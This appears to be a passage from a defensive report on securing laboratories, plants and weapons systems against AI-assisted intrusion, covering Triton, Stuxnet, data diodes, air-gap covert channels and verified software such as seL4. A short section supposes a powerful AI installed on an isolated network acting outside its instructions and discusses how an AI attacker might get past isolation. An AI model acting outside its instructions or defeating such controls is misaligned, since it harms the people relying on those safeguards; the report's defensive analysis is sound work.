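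In a relief valve, a spring holds the outlet shut until the pressure behind it overcomes the spring, and no digital message can alter the spring. However, the valve opens at only one pressure, and a technician has to visit to change it. Whatever the valve releases also has to go somewhere, which is a problem if it is infectious. A hard-wired limit, such as the float switch or a stop that cuts a crane's motor at the end of its rail, can't be changed by a message either, so an operator with a good reason to exceed it cannot do so from the control room.

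An interlock wired into the equipment protects against digital intrusion better than one written in software. Suppose a laboratory sterilises its liquid waste by heating it in a tank before draining it into the sewer. A programmer can write a rule into the tank's controller that keeps the drain shut until the waste is hot, but anyone who reprograms the controller can delete the rule. An electrician can instead fit a drain valve that springs shut without power, and put a temperature switch with its own sensor into the valve's power supply. An intruder who reprograms the controller then still can't open the drain until the tank is hot. However, someone must reset or replace the switch if the laboratory adopts a hotter treatment, and a broken switch leaves staff with a full tank they can't drain.

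Many industrial controllers have a physical key that selects how they operate. Efficient Plant's *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* explains that most brands offer at least "program", in which engineers load new instructions, and "run", for normal operation. Some add "remote", which typically lets software on the network choose the mode and so undoes much of the key's protection. MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* advises operators to leave the switch in the correct position and remove the key. Someone must then walk to the cabinet for every change, which probably explains why people leave the key in "program".

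A separate safety controller is more adaptable than any of these, because engineers can program it to respond to combinations of conditions that no single spring or float could detect. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes it as a computer that works independently of the ordinary controls and monitors the process for dangerous conditions, such as too much heat or pressure. When it detects one, it stops the process, usually through equipment that the ordinary controls cannot override. It can also put its outputs into a known safe state if its processors fail or it loses power. But because it is programmable, an intruder who gains access to it may be able to change which conditions make it stop the process.

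How easily an intruder can reach the safety controller depends on how it is connected to the plant's other systems. Many sites put it on the same network as everything else, which saves cable and lets operators see its readings on their usual screens. A read-only firewall is safer, but engineers must then use a dedicated workstation to change the safety program. Dragos considers this a modest burden because such changes are rare. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, is stronger still. Complete separation is the strictest option, but the plant then can't use the safety sensors to run its ordinary process.

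### Triton

The best-known attack on safety controllers hit Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, in 2017. The malware became known as Triton, after the plant's Triconex safety controllers. In June, one of these controllers shut down part of the plant for no visible reason. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it, took it to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News, so the plant restarted. On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex while the control room's screens showed nothing wrong. This time investigators searched more widely and found malware in at least six safety controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week. One investigator said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion.

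The intruders had entered the office network through a badly configured firewall, then moved into the operational technology (OT) and on to the safety system. They had also breached the plant's ordinary control system, supplied by another company, as Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports. The same people could therefore reach both the equipment that could create a dangerous condition and the equipment that should have stopped it. The US indictment of a Russian programmer alleges that the conspirators meant to make the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* adds that they later tried, without success, to hack an American company that ran similar refineries. These remain allegations, but the US government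 publicly blames the research institute where the man worked.

The controller detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, as Schneider Electric's experts emphasised it was designed to do. But the fault came from bugs in the malware, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Better-tested malware might have gone unnoticed until the intruders wanted to use it. The AI models on AISI's Zero Energy range built and repaired their own tools, so it would be unwise to count on the next intruder making the same kind of mistake.

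Redundancy did not keep the intruders out either. Each Triconex controller has three processor modules that vote on every output, and the controller takes a module out of service if its result differs from the other two. This protects very well against a random fault in one module, but much less against a malicious program that reaches all three, because they run the same logic by design.

The key switches might have made more difference. Staff had left the cabinets unlocked and the switches in "program" while the plant was running, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers in that position. But CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the American government's cybersecurity agency, found that a compromised controller accepted the malware's commands whatever the position of its key. A switch that physically breaks the path for new instructions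 does not have this weakness, because it does not rely on software that an intruder could have altered.

The older controller also had a previously unknown flaw, so careless staff were not solely to blame. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products, but Schneider later described the flaw and fixed it in a version released in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that vulnerable versions were still in use. Its advice to operators includes isolating safety networks, locking cabinets, regularly auditing the keys, and having an alarm in the control room whenever a switch is in "program".

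It is uncertain how close Petro Rabigh came to a disaster. Dragos considered such an attack much more likely to cause a shutdown than an explosion. To cause physical damage, an intruder would have to understand the particular plant in detail and find a point where no mechanical protection backed up the safety controller. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn enough through network espionage alone. That judgement is probably less secure now that Booz Allen's models have attacked industrial equipment without manuals, although moving a robot arm is much simpler than causing an explosion at a refinery. The point about mechanical protection still holds, because a relief valve works the same way however capable the intruder is.

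### Three barriers and a shared cause

Designers often justify using several barriers by multiplying their probabilities of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that three barriers stand between an intruder and a catastrophe, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing during an attack. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125, about once in 8,000 attacks.

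Now suppose that 20 percent of each barrier's failures come from one cause that defeats all three, such as a flaw in a shared controller. The probability of this common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The three barriers can also fail independently, each with probability 0.04, which adds 0.04³, or 0.000064. The total is about 0.010, roughly 80 times the probability for fully independent barriers.

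| Illustrative arrangement | Probability that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Three barriers, independent failures | 0.000125 |
| Three barriers, 20% of failures from one cause | 0.010064 |
| Four barriers, 20% of failures from one cause | 0.010003 |
| Three barriers, 2% of failures from one cause | 0.001118 |

A fourth barrier of the same kind would add almost no protection here, because the shared cause defeats it too. Cutting the shared portion from 20 percent to 2 percent makes the system about nine times safer without adding any equipment. But nobody really knows how large the shared portion is. Engineers can estimate it from accident records, but an attacker, unlike an accident, deliberately searches for a flaw that the barriers have in common. If the attacker can always find one, the three barriers protect no better than a single barrier, and the probability rises to 0.05.

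Organisations create shared causes of failure for sensible reasons. A company that buys one type of controller for every site needs less staff training and fewer spare parts. Freeman and colleagues warn that an attack on such a device could damage so many units that the company would not have enough people to replace them. A shared power supply, maintenance laptop, contractor or gateway like the one in Booz Allen's test can also cause several barriers to fail together.

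AI probably makes shared flaws easier to find, and a flaw in a widely sold controller justifies far more research than one specific to a single building. The best-protected products may be safe from this for a while, since neither model solved Irregular's Elite challenges. Manufacturers can use the same models to check their designs before sale, and one fix then helps every customer. But someone still has to install the fix, which can happen slowly, as it did with the old Triconex controllers.

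### A thousand attempts

A barrier is also weaker when an attacker can easily repeat attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. If *p* = 0.001 is the chance that the barrier contains a usable flaw at all, more attempts don't help the attacker, and the overall risk after a thousand attempts is 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent. Learning raises the risk, because an agent that keeps notes on its failures has a better chance on each new attempt. Detection may lower it by ending the series early.

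Varying equipment so that weaknesses are independent has a clearer benefit within a site than between sites. Suppose attackers make one attempt on each of a thousand laboratories, again with a 0.001 chance of success each. If the laboratories' weaknesses are unrelated, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is breached. If they all use identical equipment, so that the same flaw opens either all of them or none, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all thousand are breached. For a pathogen that spreads between people, one breach may be enough, so on these numbers uniform equipment looks better. In practice, attackers would put much more effort into finding a flaw that opens a thousand laboratories, so the chance of breaching them all would be higher than 0.1 percent.

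If an attacker can make unlimited attempts, any chance of success per attempt (*p*) above zero will eventually let one succeed. This is the strongest argument for INL's distinction between protections and mitigations. A better password makes *p* smaller, while a working float switch removes the digital route to an overflow. The attacker can then only wait for the switch to break or persuade somebody to bypass it.

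### Dissimilar barriers and their upkeep

Nuclear power engineers dealt with shared software faults well before AI could look for them. When Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation assessed the EPR, a French-designed reactor, it had significant concerns about the architecture of the control systems. The designers addressed these concerns by claiming less reliability for the computer-based safety systems, adding a safety system with no computer, providing manual controls, and letting the main protection system send data to less important systems but not receive data from them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor uses three different technical platforms and has a backup in case a common cause disables the computerised systems.

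A site can make its safeguards dissimilar by buying controllers from two manufacturers or by adding a barrier without software, and AI may not affect these approaches equally. Two manufacturers' controllers force an attacker to research two products, but AI makes that research easier, and the products may share a component that neither manufacturer wrote. A barrier without software gives the attacker nothing to reprogram, so it is probably the better purchase if the site can afford only one of the two.

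The usual objection is that every extra part can break and needs maintenance. The NRC (1993), the American nuclear regulator, described a case in which a technician rebooted a processor to clear some alarms and disabled a plant's diverse shutdown system, a backup for stopping the reactor that is built differently from the main system. It stayed disabled until an engineer noticed. The technician had not had enough training on that system, which is a predictable problem with equipment that differs from everything else on site. Replacing old equipment with digital versions does not avoid the trouble, since Stabler, Higgins and Kramer (2000) found that digital equipment in nuclear plants brought additional failure modes.

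Extra barriers also cause false stops. If each of three devices stops the process by mistake once in ten years, the site will have a false stop about every three years and four months. Voting between devices reduces this but makes them less independent. The twelve principles in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Guidance* (2023) include both layered defences and simpler design, which can conflict. Freeman and colleagues accept that any change may introduce new risk, and want its costs and benefits reviewed before installation.

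The objection is strong against adding a fourth computer to watch the other three, but much weaker against adding one float switch at a choke point, provided that someone tests the switch on a schedule and records the result. Where a system already has several similar layers, replacing one with something simpler may improve safety without adding upkeep.

False stops matter most where stopping is dangerous. A refinery can usually shut down safely, and Petro Rabigh lost little more than a week's production. A laboratory that stops its fans may lose part of its containment. Locking nuclear weapons whenever a sensor is in doubt makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but an enemy who can create that doubt may be able to disarm the force.

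## Separating networks with air gaps, one-way links and content filters

A site that cannot safely stop its equipment depends more on keeping intruders away from the controls. It usually does this by limiting what can pass between the controls and everything else. The common forms of separation, from weakest to strongest, are a firewall between two zones of a network, a cross-domain guard, a data diode and an air gap.

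| Separation | What goes in | What comes out | Who can change it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalled zones | Any traffic the rules allow, often including commands | Any traffic the rules allow | An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password | Loose rules, or one trusted machine with connections on both sides |
| Cross-domain guard | Listed kinds of message or file, after checks | Listed kinds, after checks for secrets | Specialist administrators, after a review | A flaw in the filter, or harmful content that satisfies the rules |
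| Data diode pointing outwards | Nothing through the diode | A stream of copied data | Someone who rewires it on site | Another way in, such as a laptop or a forgotten cable |
| Air gap | Whatever people carry in | Whatever people carry out | Anyone who can plug in a device | A memory stick, or a connection that nobody recorded |

### Firewalls, guards and diodes

A firewall checks the address and type of each piece of traffic and allows or blocks it according to a list of rules. Engineers use firewalls to divide a network into zones, so that a receptionist's computer cannot connect directly to a fan controller. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that a zone may have no security policy of its own beyond these rules. Many sites don't separate their equipment even this much. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs,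 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that operational technology (OT) and medical devices often share a segment with other equipment. Forescout sells products for this problem, but the 13% figure would have to be very wrong for full isolation to be normal.

A cross-domain guard checks, filters and often rebuilds data passing between networks with different levels of trust. It ends the incoming connection, inspects the contents, and sends a new message onward if they pass. It blocks everything else by default. Guards work best on short messages in a fixed format. The security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, suggests checking that a number field holds only numbers and that each entry has an acceptable length. The guard's checks become harder to trust with each additional file type it accepts.

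The guard is also a computer that reads data from an untrusted network, so an attacker can look for flaws in it. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, written by Bratus for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, recommends generating the checking code automatically from a precise model of the data format, so that the code provably performs every check. This matters more now that AI models can learn about hardened services by experimenting on them, as they did on the Zero Energy range. Restricting the guard to one kind of short message leaves them very little to experiment with.

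A data diode uses hardware instead of rules to keep traffic one-way. One side has a transmitter, the other has a receiver, and there is no return path. Which way it should point depends on the harm the owner fears. An intelligence agency that wants to keep secrets in can point it inwards, so that reports enter and nothing leaves. Malware can still enter, but it cannot send anything back through the diode. GCSB's manual gives this as the main benefit, because an attacker then needs separate paths for breaking in and for taking data out. A reactor or laboratory that wants to keep commands out should point the diode outwards. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions restore two-way communication, and the protection then depends mostly on the filters beside them.

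### A pressure reading goes out

Suppose a containment laboratory wants the university's maintenance office to see the air pressure in its inner rooms. A gauge measures the pressure every second and sends each reading to a controller. A server inside the protected network collects the readings and prepares them for the diode.

Most network software requires the receiver to confirm that each piece of data has arrived, but a diode blocks any reply. The inside server therefore sends the confirmations itself and passes the readings on as a one-way stream. It numbers the readings and may send each one twice. A second server, outside, checks the numbering, discards duplicates and displays the result. If readings go missing, it can raise an alarm but can't request them again.

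An intruder who takes over the maintenance office can falsify its copy of the readings but cannot use the diode to reach the gauge or the fans. The diode does not protect against a faulty gauge or a controller that is already compromised, because it passes on whatever readings it receives.

The arrangement can also save money. SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, found that collecting facility data by hand could cost thousands of dollars in travel and labour and leave managers with data that was six months old. A diode could supply the data continuously for less than the cost of one business trip.

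### A software update comes in

If the manufacturer of the fan controller fixes a flaw and the laboratory wants the new software, the site needs another path to bring it in, because the outward diode only carries data out.

Staff download the update onto an outside machine and check the manufacturer's digital signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the manufacturer's secret key signed exactly this file. The file could still be unsafe if an intruder stole the key or altered the software before the manufacturer signed it.

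Next, scanners compare the file with known malware and look for suspicious behaviour. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Data transfer and upload protection* notes that ordinary documents and images can hide malicious scripts that these scanners miss.

If the file is a document, the site can then take it apart, discard anything that does not belong in that format, and build a clean copy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers this more effective than trying to detect malware, where it is possible. It is hardly possible for a software update, because the update is itself a program and a filter cannot simply strip out the code. Changing any part of the update also invalidates its signature. OPSWAT, a company that sells tools for these transfers, says that firmware bundles and similar files are difficult or impossible to inspect with traditional tools. Sites usually run the update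 in an isolated area instead, ideally on a spare controller, and see what it does. Malware that activates only on a certain date or in a certain building can pass this test.

Finally, a person releases the file after confirming that the engineers asked for this version and that its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file, matches one the manufacturer sent by another route. Nobody can verify millions of machine instructions by reading them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that human reviewers are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as files become longer or more frequent.

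The outward path is easier to secure because a reading can take relatively few values. A four-digit pressure reading has 10,000 possible values, and the receiving software can reject anything else. A 10-megabyte software update sent inward contains 80 million bits, and almost any of them could matter. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do. Sites can make the inward path safer by using it rarely and accepting little data, but they can't make it as safe as the outward one.

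### Stuxnet

An air-gapped system has no network connection, but it still needs updates. The Australian agency writes that people who pass removable media between systems have "effectively removed or bridged the air gap". If nobody filters the contents of the memory stick, an air gap may be weaker in practice than a well-run guard.

The standard example of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010 after damaging centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control network had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on memory sticks and in the project files that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Symantec, an American security company, traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, and later research identified these as industrial firms, including suppliers of control equipment. The attackers apparently infected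 companies whose staff or files were likely to reach the plant. How the first copy entered Natanz remains disputed, and Dutch journalists have reported that a recruited engineer carried it in.

Once inside, Stuxnet could, without outside instructions, recognise the right equipment, change the speed of the centrifuges and show operators recordings of normal readings. Copies on the same network could update each other. Some of its components had valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges.

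Stuxnet also shows how hard it is to attack a system across an air gap. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment before they began, and probably copies of it to practise on. Most analysts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. The gap would probably have kept out almost anyone else at the time.

### Heat, noise and radio

Researchers have also shown that an isolated computer can leak data without a memory stick. Much of this work comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. They have made computers send signals by changing their temperature, fan speed and magnetic fields, and the faint radio waves from their memory chips. The rates below are the highest the researchers reported, and they generally fall with distance.

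| Signal | Best rate | Greatest distance | Time for a 256-bit encryption key | Time for a 10-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 centimetres | 32 hours | About 1,100 years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 8 metres | 17 minutes | About 10 years |
| Magnetic field | 40 bits per second | 1.5 metres | 6 seconds | 23 days |
| Radio from memory chips | 1,000 bits per second | 7 metres | A quarter of a second | 22 hours |

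Almost all of these methods require malware already on the isolated computer, for example to vary a fan's speed so that it encodes an encryption key. They also require a receiver nearby, such as an infected phone. They therefore help an intruder who is already inside send out secrets, but rarely help anyone get in. An eavesdropper can sometimes pick up the natural emissions of a screen or keyboard without planting anything, but this reveals only what the machine is processing and gives no control over it.

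Covert signals are a minor worry for a laboratory's fans but matter more for launch codes, which are short enough to leak through even a very slow channel. Distance and a ban on phones protect against most of the signals in the table. Metal shielding blocks radio, but Guri's team found that low-frequency magnetic signals could pass through it.

### The rules for American reactors

Military networks are secret, so the most useful public model of layered separation comes from civil nuclear power. The 2009 American regulation 10 CFR 73.54, published in the eCFR as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires plants to give "high assurance" that they can protect the systems used for safety, security and emergency response, and any support systems whose compromise would affect them. It requires several layers of defence but does not mention diodes or air gaps.

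The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (revised 2023), describes in technical detail one acceptable way to satisfy the rule, though a plant may propose another. The example in the NRC's draft of the revision has five security levels, with safety and security systems in Level 4, the highest. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers hardware to software for enforcing this one-way flow.

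According to the draft, a diode alone is not enough, because an attacker could bypass it through a supplier, portable media, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment. For the same reason, plants must protect a stand-alone computer as diligently as a connected one, and must also protect the laptop that technicians use to program controllers. Staff should trace every cable from a critical device to its end, or use an electronic check that is at least as good. When updating equipment behind a diode, plants should ensure that the file contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it in transit. Previously unknown malware in a genuine update from a compromised supplier would pass both checks.

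Plants appear to have built the layers. According to a 2026 NRC inspection procedure, earlier inspections verified that plants had separated their higher security levels from the lower ones. This is evidence that the design is practical, but not that it would stop a highly capable AI. The rule requires protection only up to the "design basis threat", the attacker that the NRC tells plants to plan for. If AI gives ordinary criminals abilities beyond that, a plant that fully complies could still be vulnerable.

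Designers of newer reactors can plan the layers before anyone lays a cable. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) places each system in a zone according to the importance of its function, and says this work can begin as early as the design of individual systems. A separate rule, the eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, covers plants licensed under a newer framework. The NRC proposed revised guidance for these plants in *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026).

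The reactor model would suit a containment laboratory fairly well. The laboratory's fans and valves seldom need outside instructions, so they could sit in the innermost level and only send data outwards. The model suits nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) less well, because warning data must enter the most protected part of the system and orders must leave it, both within minutes. NC3 would therefore need guards that pass only a few fixed kinds of message.

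### The 2025 breaches at the nuclear weapons agency

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at many organisations. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) quotes the department's press secretary confirming that the effects began on 18 July. Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reports that Microsoft had identified three Chinese groups using the flaws and that other attackers were still under investigation.

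The attackers also got into the IT systems of the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in the American stockpile. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* summarises an investigation of the breach by the trade publication CSO. Accounts differ on the details. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* quotes CSO as dating the intrusion to August and leaving open whether Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible.

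Nobody has published evidence that the attackers reached classified or production systems. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said no sensitive or classified information was known to be compromised. An unnamed source told Fortune (2020) much the same about the SolarWinds intrusion. Outside specialists infer that the Kansas City plant isolates its production equipment from its office network, but the government has not confirmed this.

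The case is weak evidence for separation, because the outcome would be the same whether separation worked or attackers who were breaking into organisations in bulk never tried to go further. The department credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw, for the small number of affected systems.

People can undo this kind of separation without any attacker. A guard around a classified network does not protect a secret that somebody has typed into an ordinary computer. In September 2025 the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) announced an inquiry into the processing of classified information on unapproved computers at an NNSA laboratory in California. A few weeks earlier, the department's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025) settled a case over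 the disclosure of classified information to unauthorised staff at Kansas City. The department did not link either case to the SharePoint attacks.

### An AI without its own computers

Isolation probably hinders an AI attacker more than a human one, because models like those that solved Zero Energy rely on rapid trial and error. An attack that needs 1,000 exchanges with the target would take about 17 hours over a network, at one exchange a minute. It would take 83 years if each exchange depended on a memory stick that enters the site and comes back out once a month.

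The model also needs hardware that can run it. The strongest models need specialised chips in a data centre, and a fan controller could not hold even a small fraction of such a model. An attacker could send in a much smaller one. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) can be compressed to about 4 gigabytes, small enough to fit on any memory stick and run on a decent office computer. It would be far less capable, and its heavy use of the computer might reveal it, but small models keep improving. Sending those 4 gigabytes over the fastest covert channel in the table would take about a year, even if the channel could carry data inwards.

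A capable AI would more likely follow the approach of Stuxnet's developers, who studied the target from outside, practised on a copy and sent in a finished program that needed no further instructions. AI could make each of these steps easier, especially where the target uses commercial equipment. The program would still have to cope with any wrong guesses its developer had made about the target. The best protection is to keep plans, equipment lists and maintenance records secret, but laboratories are not used to doing this for ventilation systems.

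All of this assumes that the AI starts outside the isolated network. If an organisation installs a powerful model on that network, perhaps to analyse intelligence or manage maintenance, it also supplies the computers needed to run the model, which an attacker could not have carried in. The developer can no longer monitor the model remotely, and if the model acts outside its instructions, it is already on the same network as the equipment that the air gap was meant to protect. A site could instead put the model on a separate isolated network with no connection to the controls.

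### What isolation costs

An isolated computer usually receives security fixes late, because each one has to go through a slow transfer process. Suppose a connected machine gets a fix after one day and an isolated one after 90 days. The isolated machine is exposed to that flaw for 90 times as long, so isolation still helps if it cuts an attacker's daily chances of reaching the flaw by more than a factor of 90. A real gap with a few supervised transfers a year probably does. A nominal gap that contractors cross every week with their own laptops may not, and could leave the owner with outdated software and little protection.

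Sealing a network also makes attacks harder to detect. A security company with hundreds of customers can recognise a new attack at one and look for it at the rest, but it cannot monitor a sealed network. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that specialists expect AI to give defenders of industrial equipment capabilities they have never had. Many such tools run in outside data centres. An outward diode can send the site's logs to these tools, so it is a better choice than a complete gap for many laboratories, provided the logs contain nothing secret.

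Analysts outside still can't send a command back through the diode to disconnect a compromised machine. They have to telephone somebody on site who is trained and authorised to act. A site that relies on this arrangement needs someone like this on duty day and night to respond to an attack that takes 16 minutes.

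## Reducing software flaws through proof, safer languages and patching

Even a site with well-separated networks needs programs that read incoming data, such as the filter in a cross-domain guard or the software that loads updates. An intruder who reaches one of these programs gains little if it has no usable flaws. Developers can reduce the number of flaws by proving a program correct, writing it in a language that prevents common mistakes, or patching it before attackers exploit it.

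### Proving a freezer lock correct

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Suppose a laboratory wants its pathogen freezer to open only for two authorised people together. The specification might be that, for any two badges *a* and *b*, the lock opens exactly when *a* is on the authorised list, *b* is on the list, and *a* and *b* are different. A programmer then writes this code:

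```
if a is not on the list: stay locked
if b is not on the list: stay locked
otherwise: unlock
```

The code mistakenly lets one person present the same badge twice. Testers who always try the lock in pairs could easily miss this, and they can't test every possible input. If badge numbers are 32 bits long, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs of numbers. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to check them all against just one version of the list.

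A proof covers every pair of badges at once by dividing them into cases, one for each of the three ways the code can end. In the first two, one of the badges is not on the list and the code keeps the lock shut, as the specification requires. In the third, both badges are on the list and the code opens the lock, but the specification allows this only if the badges differ, which the code does not ensure. The proof fails here, exposing the mistake. Once the programmer adds a line that keeps the lock shut when *a* equals *b*, the proof succeeds. A full proof would also have to show that the code searches the list correctly.

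A separate program, the checker, then compares each step of the proof with the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small. The result of the check does not depend on whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the proof.

The checker does not test whether the specification is what the laboratory needed. For example, the designer may want the freezer to open only when two different people are present, but write a specification that requires only two different badges. Someone who reports a badge lost, gets a new one and then finds the old one can then open the freezer alone if nobody has cancelled the old badge, even though the program meets its specification.

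### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Heiser, one of its creators, writes in the overview *seL4* (2026) that the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems. His team finished the main proof in July 2009. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and coding.

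At 11 person-years per 8,500 lines, proving 20 million lines correct would take about 26,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because, according to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Dividing a program into modules helps, but for now proof suits small programs with a fixed job.

The main proof shows that the C code behaves exactly as specified. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes further proofs that a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data, interfere with its resources or obtain its secrets without permission. For some processors, another proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users of those versions need not trust the compiler, which turns C into machine code.

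The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which all of this depends. The hardware must work as described and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover information leaked through the timing of operations. Heiser adds that the proofs currently apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

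The seL4 Foundation reports no case since 2009 in which the verified code failed to match its specification, but it does report small defects in every kind of unverified code. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a serious example from July. On some older Arm processors, a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system, even in verified versions of seL4. The flaw involved the kernel's handling of the processor's cache, which the proof had assumed was correct. It affected every earlier version of seL4 for those processors.

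The next release, 17.0.0, concentrated on code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems fixed in that release. This is a hint of how verified software would fare against AI, because a company with some of the strongest models looked for flaws and those it reported lay outside the proofs. The hint is weak, since Anthropic may not have tried very hard to break the verified part.

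Verified systems have also become more practical. In 2026 seL4's developers completed the proof of isolation between programs on 64-bit Arm processors. Heiser reports that national security systems and mass-produced electric cars already use seL4. But it has no file system or device drivers, and most successful users have needed help from its creators or their former students. Newer systems built on seL4 supply these, often with very little code. One network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux version. A ventilation controller would be a good candidate for such software because it does the same few things for years.

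### A quadcopter and a helicopter

The research agency DARPA tested whether such software could protect real vehicles. In 2013, attackers it had hired took over the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, an account of the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme.

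The defenders practised on a hobbyist's quadcopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and divided the software on its main computer into partitions, and the attackers could not break in.

The helicopter needed a more gradual approach. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by researchers on the programme, describes how engineers first ran the existing software unchanged in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into several compartments with only limited communication between them. They then rewrote the critical parts, such as the code that authenticates commands. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux and expected it to have vulnerabilities. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work.

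The attackers had six weeks. When their first attempts failed, DARPA gave them control of the camera's compartment. Even with that control and all the code and documentation, they could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the helicopter. In February 2017, with people aboard, the helicopter flew its course safely despite attacks from the camera software and from a virus on a memory stick inserted during maintenance.

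Those attackers were people working for weeks, and an AI could make many more attempts. Extra attempts help less against a proof than against most defences, because the proof covers every possible input, but they help a lot against whatever the proof leaves out. The published design assumed strong encryption and did not try to prevent radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the programme's checks on incoming commands dealt only with malformed messages, so a well-formed but harmful command could still get through. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, argues more broadly in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves as proven.

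### Memory-safe languages and old code

Developers can remove one large class of flaws by using a safer programming language, without having to prove the software correct. Much critical software is written in C or C++, which let a program write outside the memory it has reserved. Suppose the freezer's software reserves space for a ten-character badge number but copies in fourteen characters. The extra four overwrite the next data in memory, which might record whether the lock is open. Attackers have long used errors like this to take control of programs.

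Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the code before it runs or by stopping the program when it attempts to access memory outside its bounds. They don't prevent mistakes in logic, such as the missing check for identical badges. A sudden stop can also be dangerous if the program controls a fan.

In 2019 Microsoft attributed about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year to memory errors. Google switched to memory-safe languages for much of its new Android code, and memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code.

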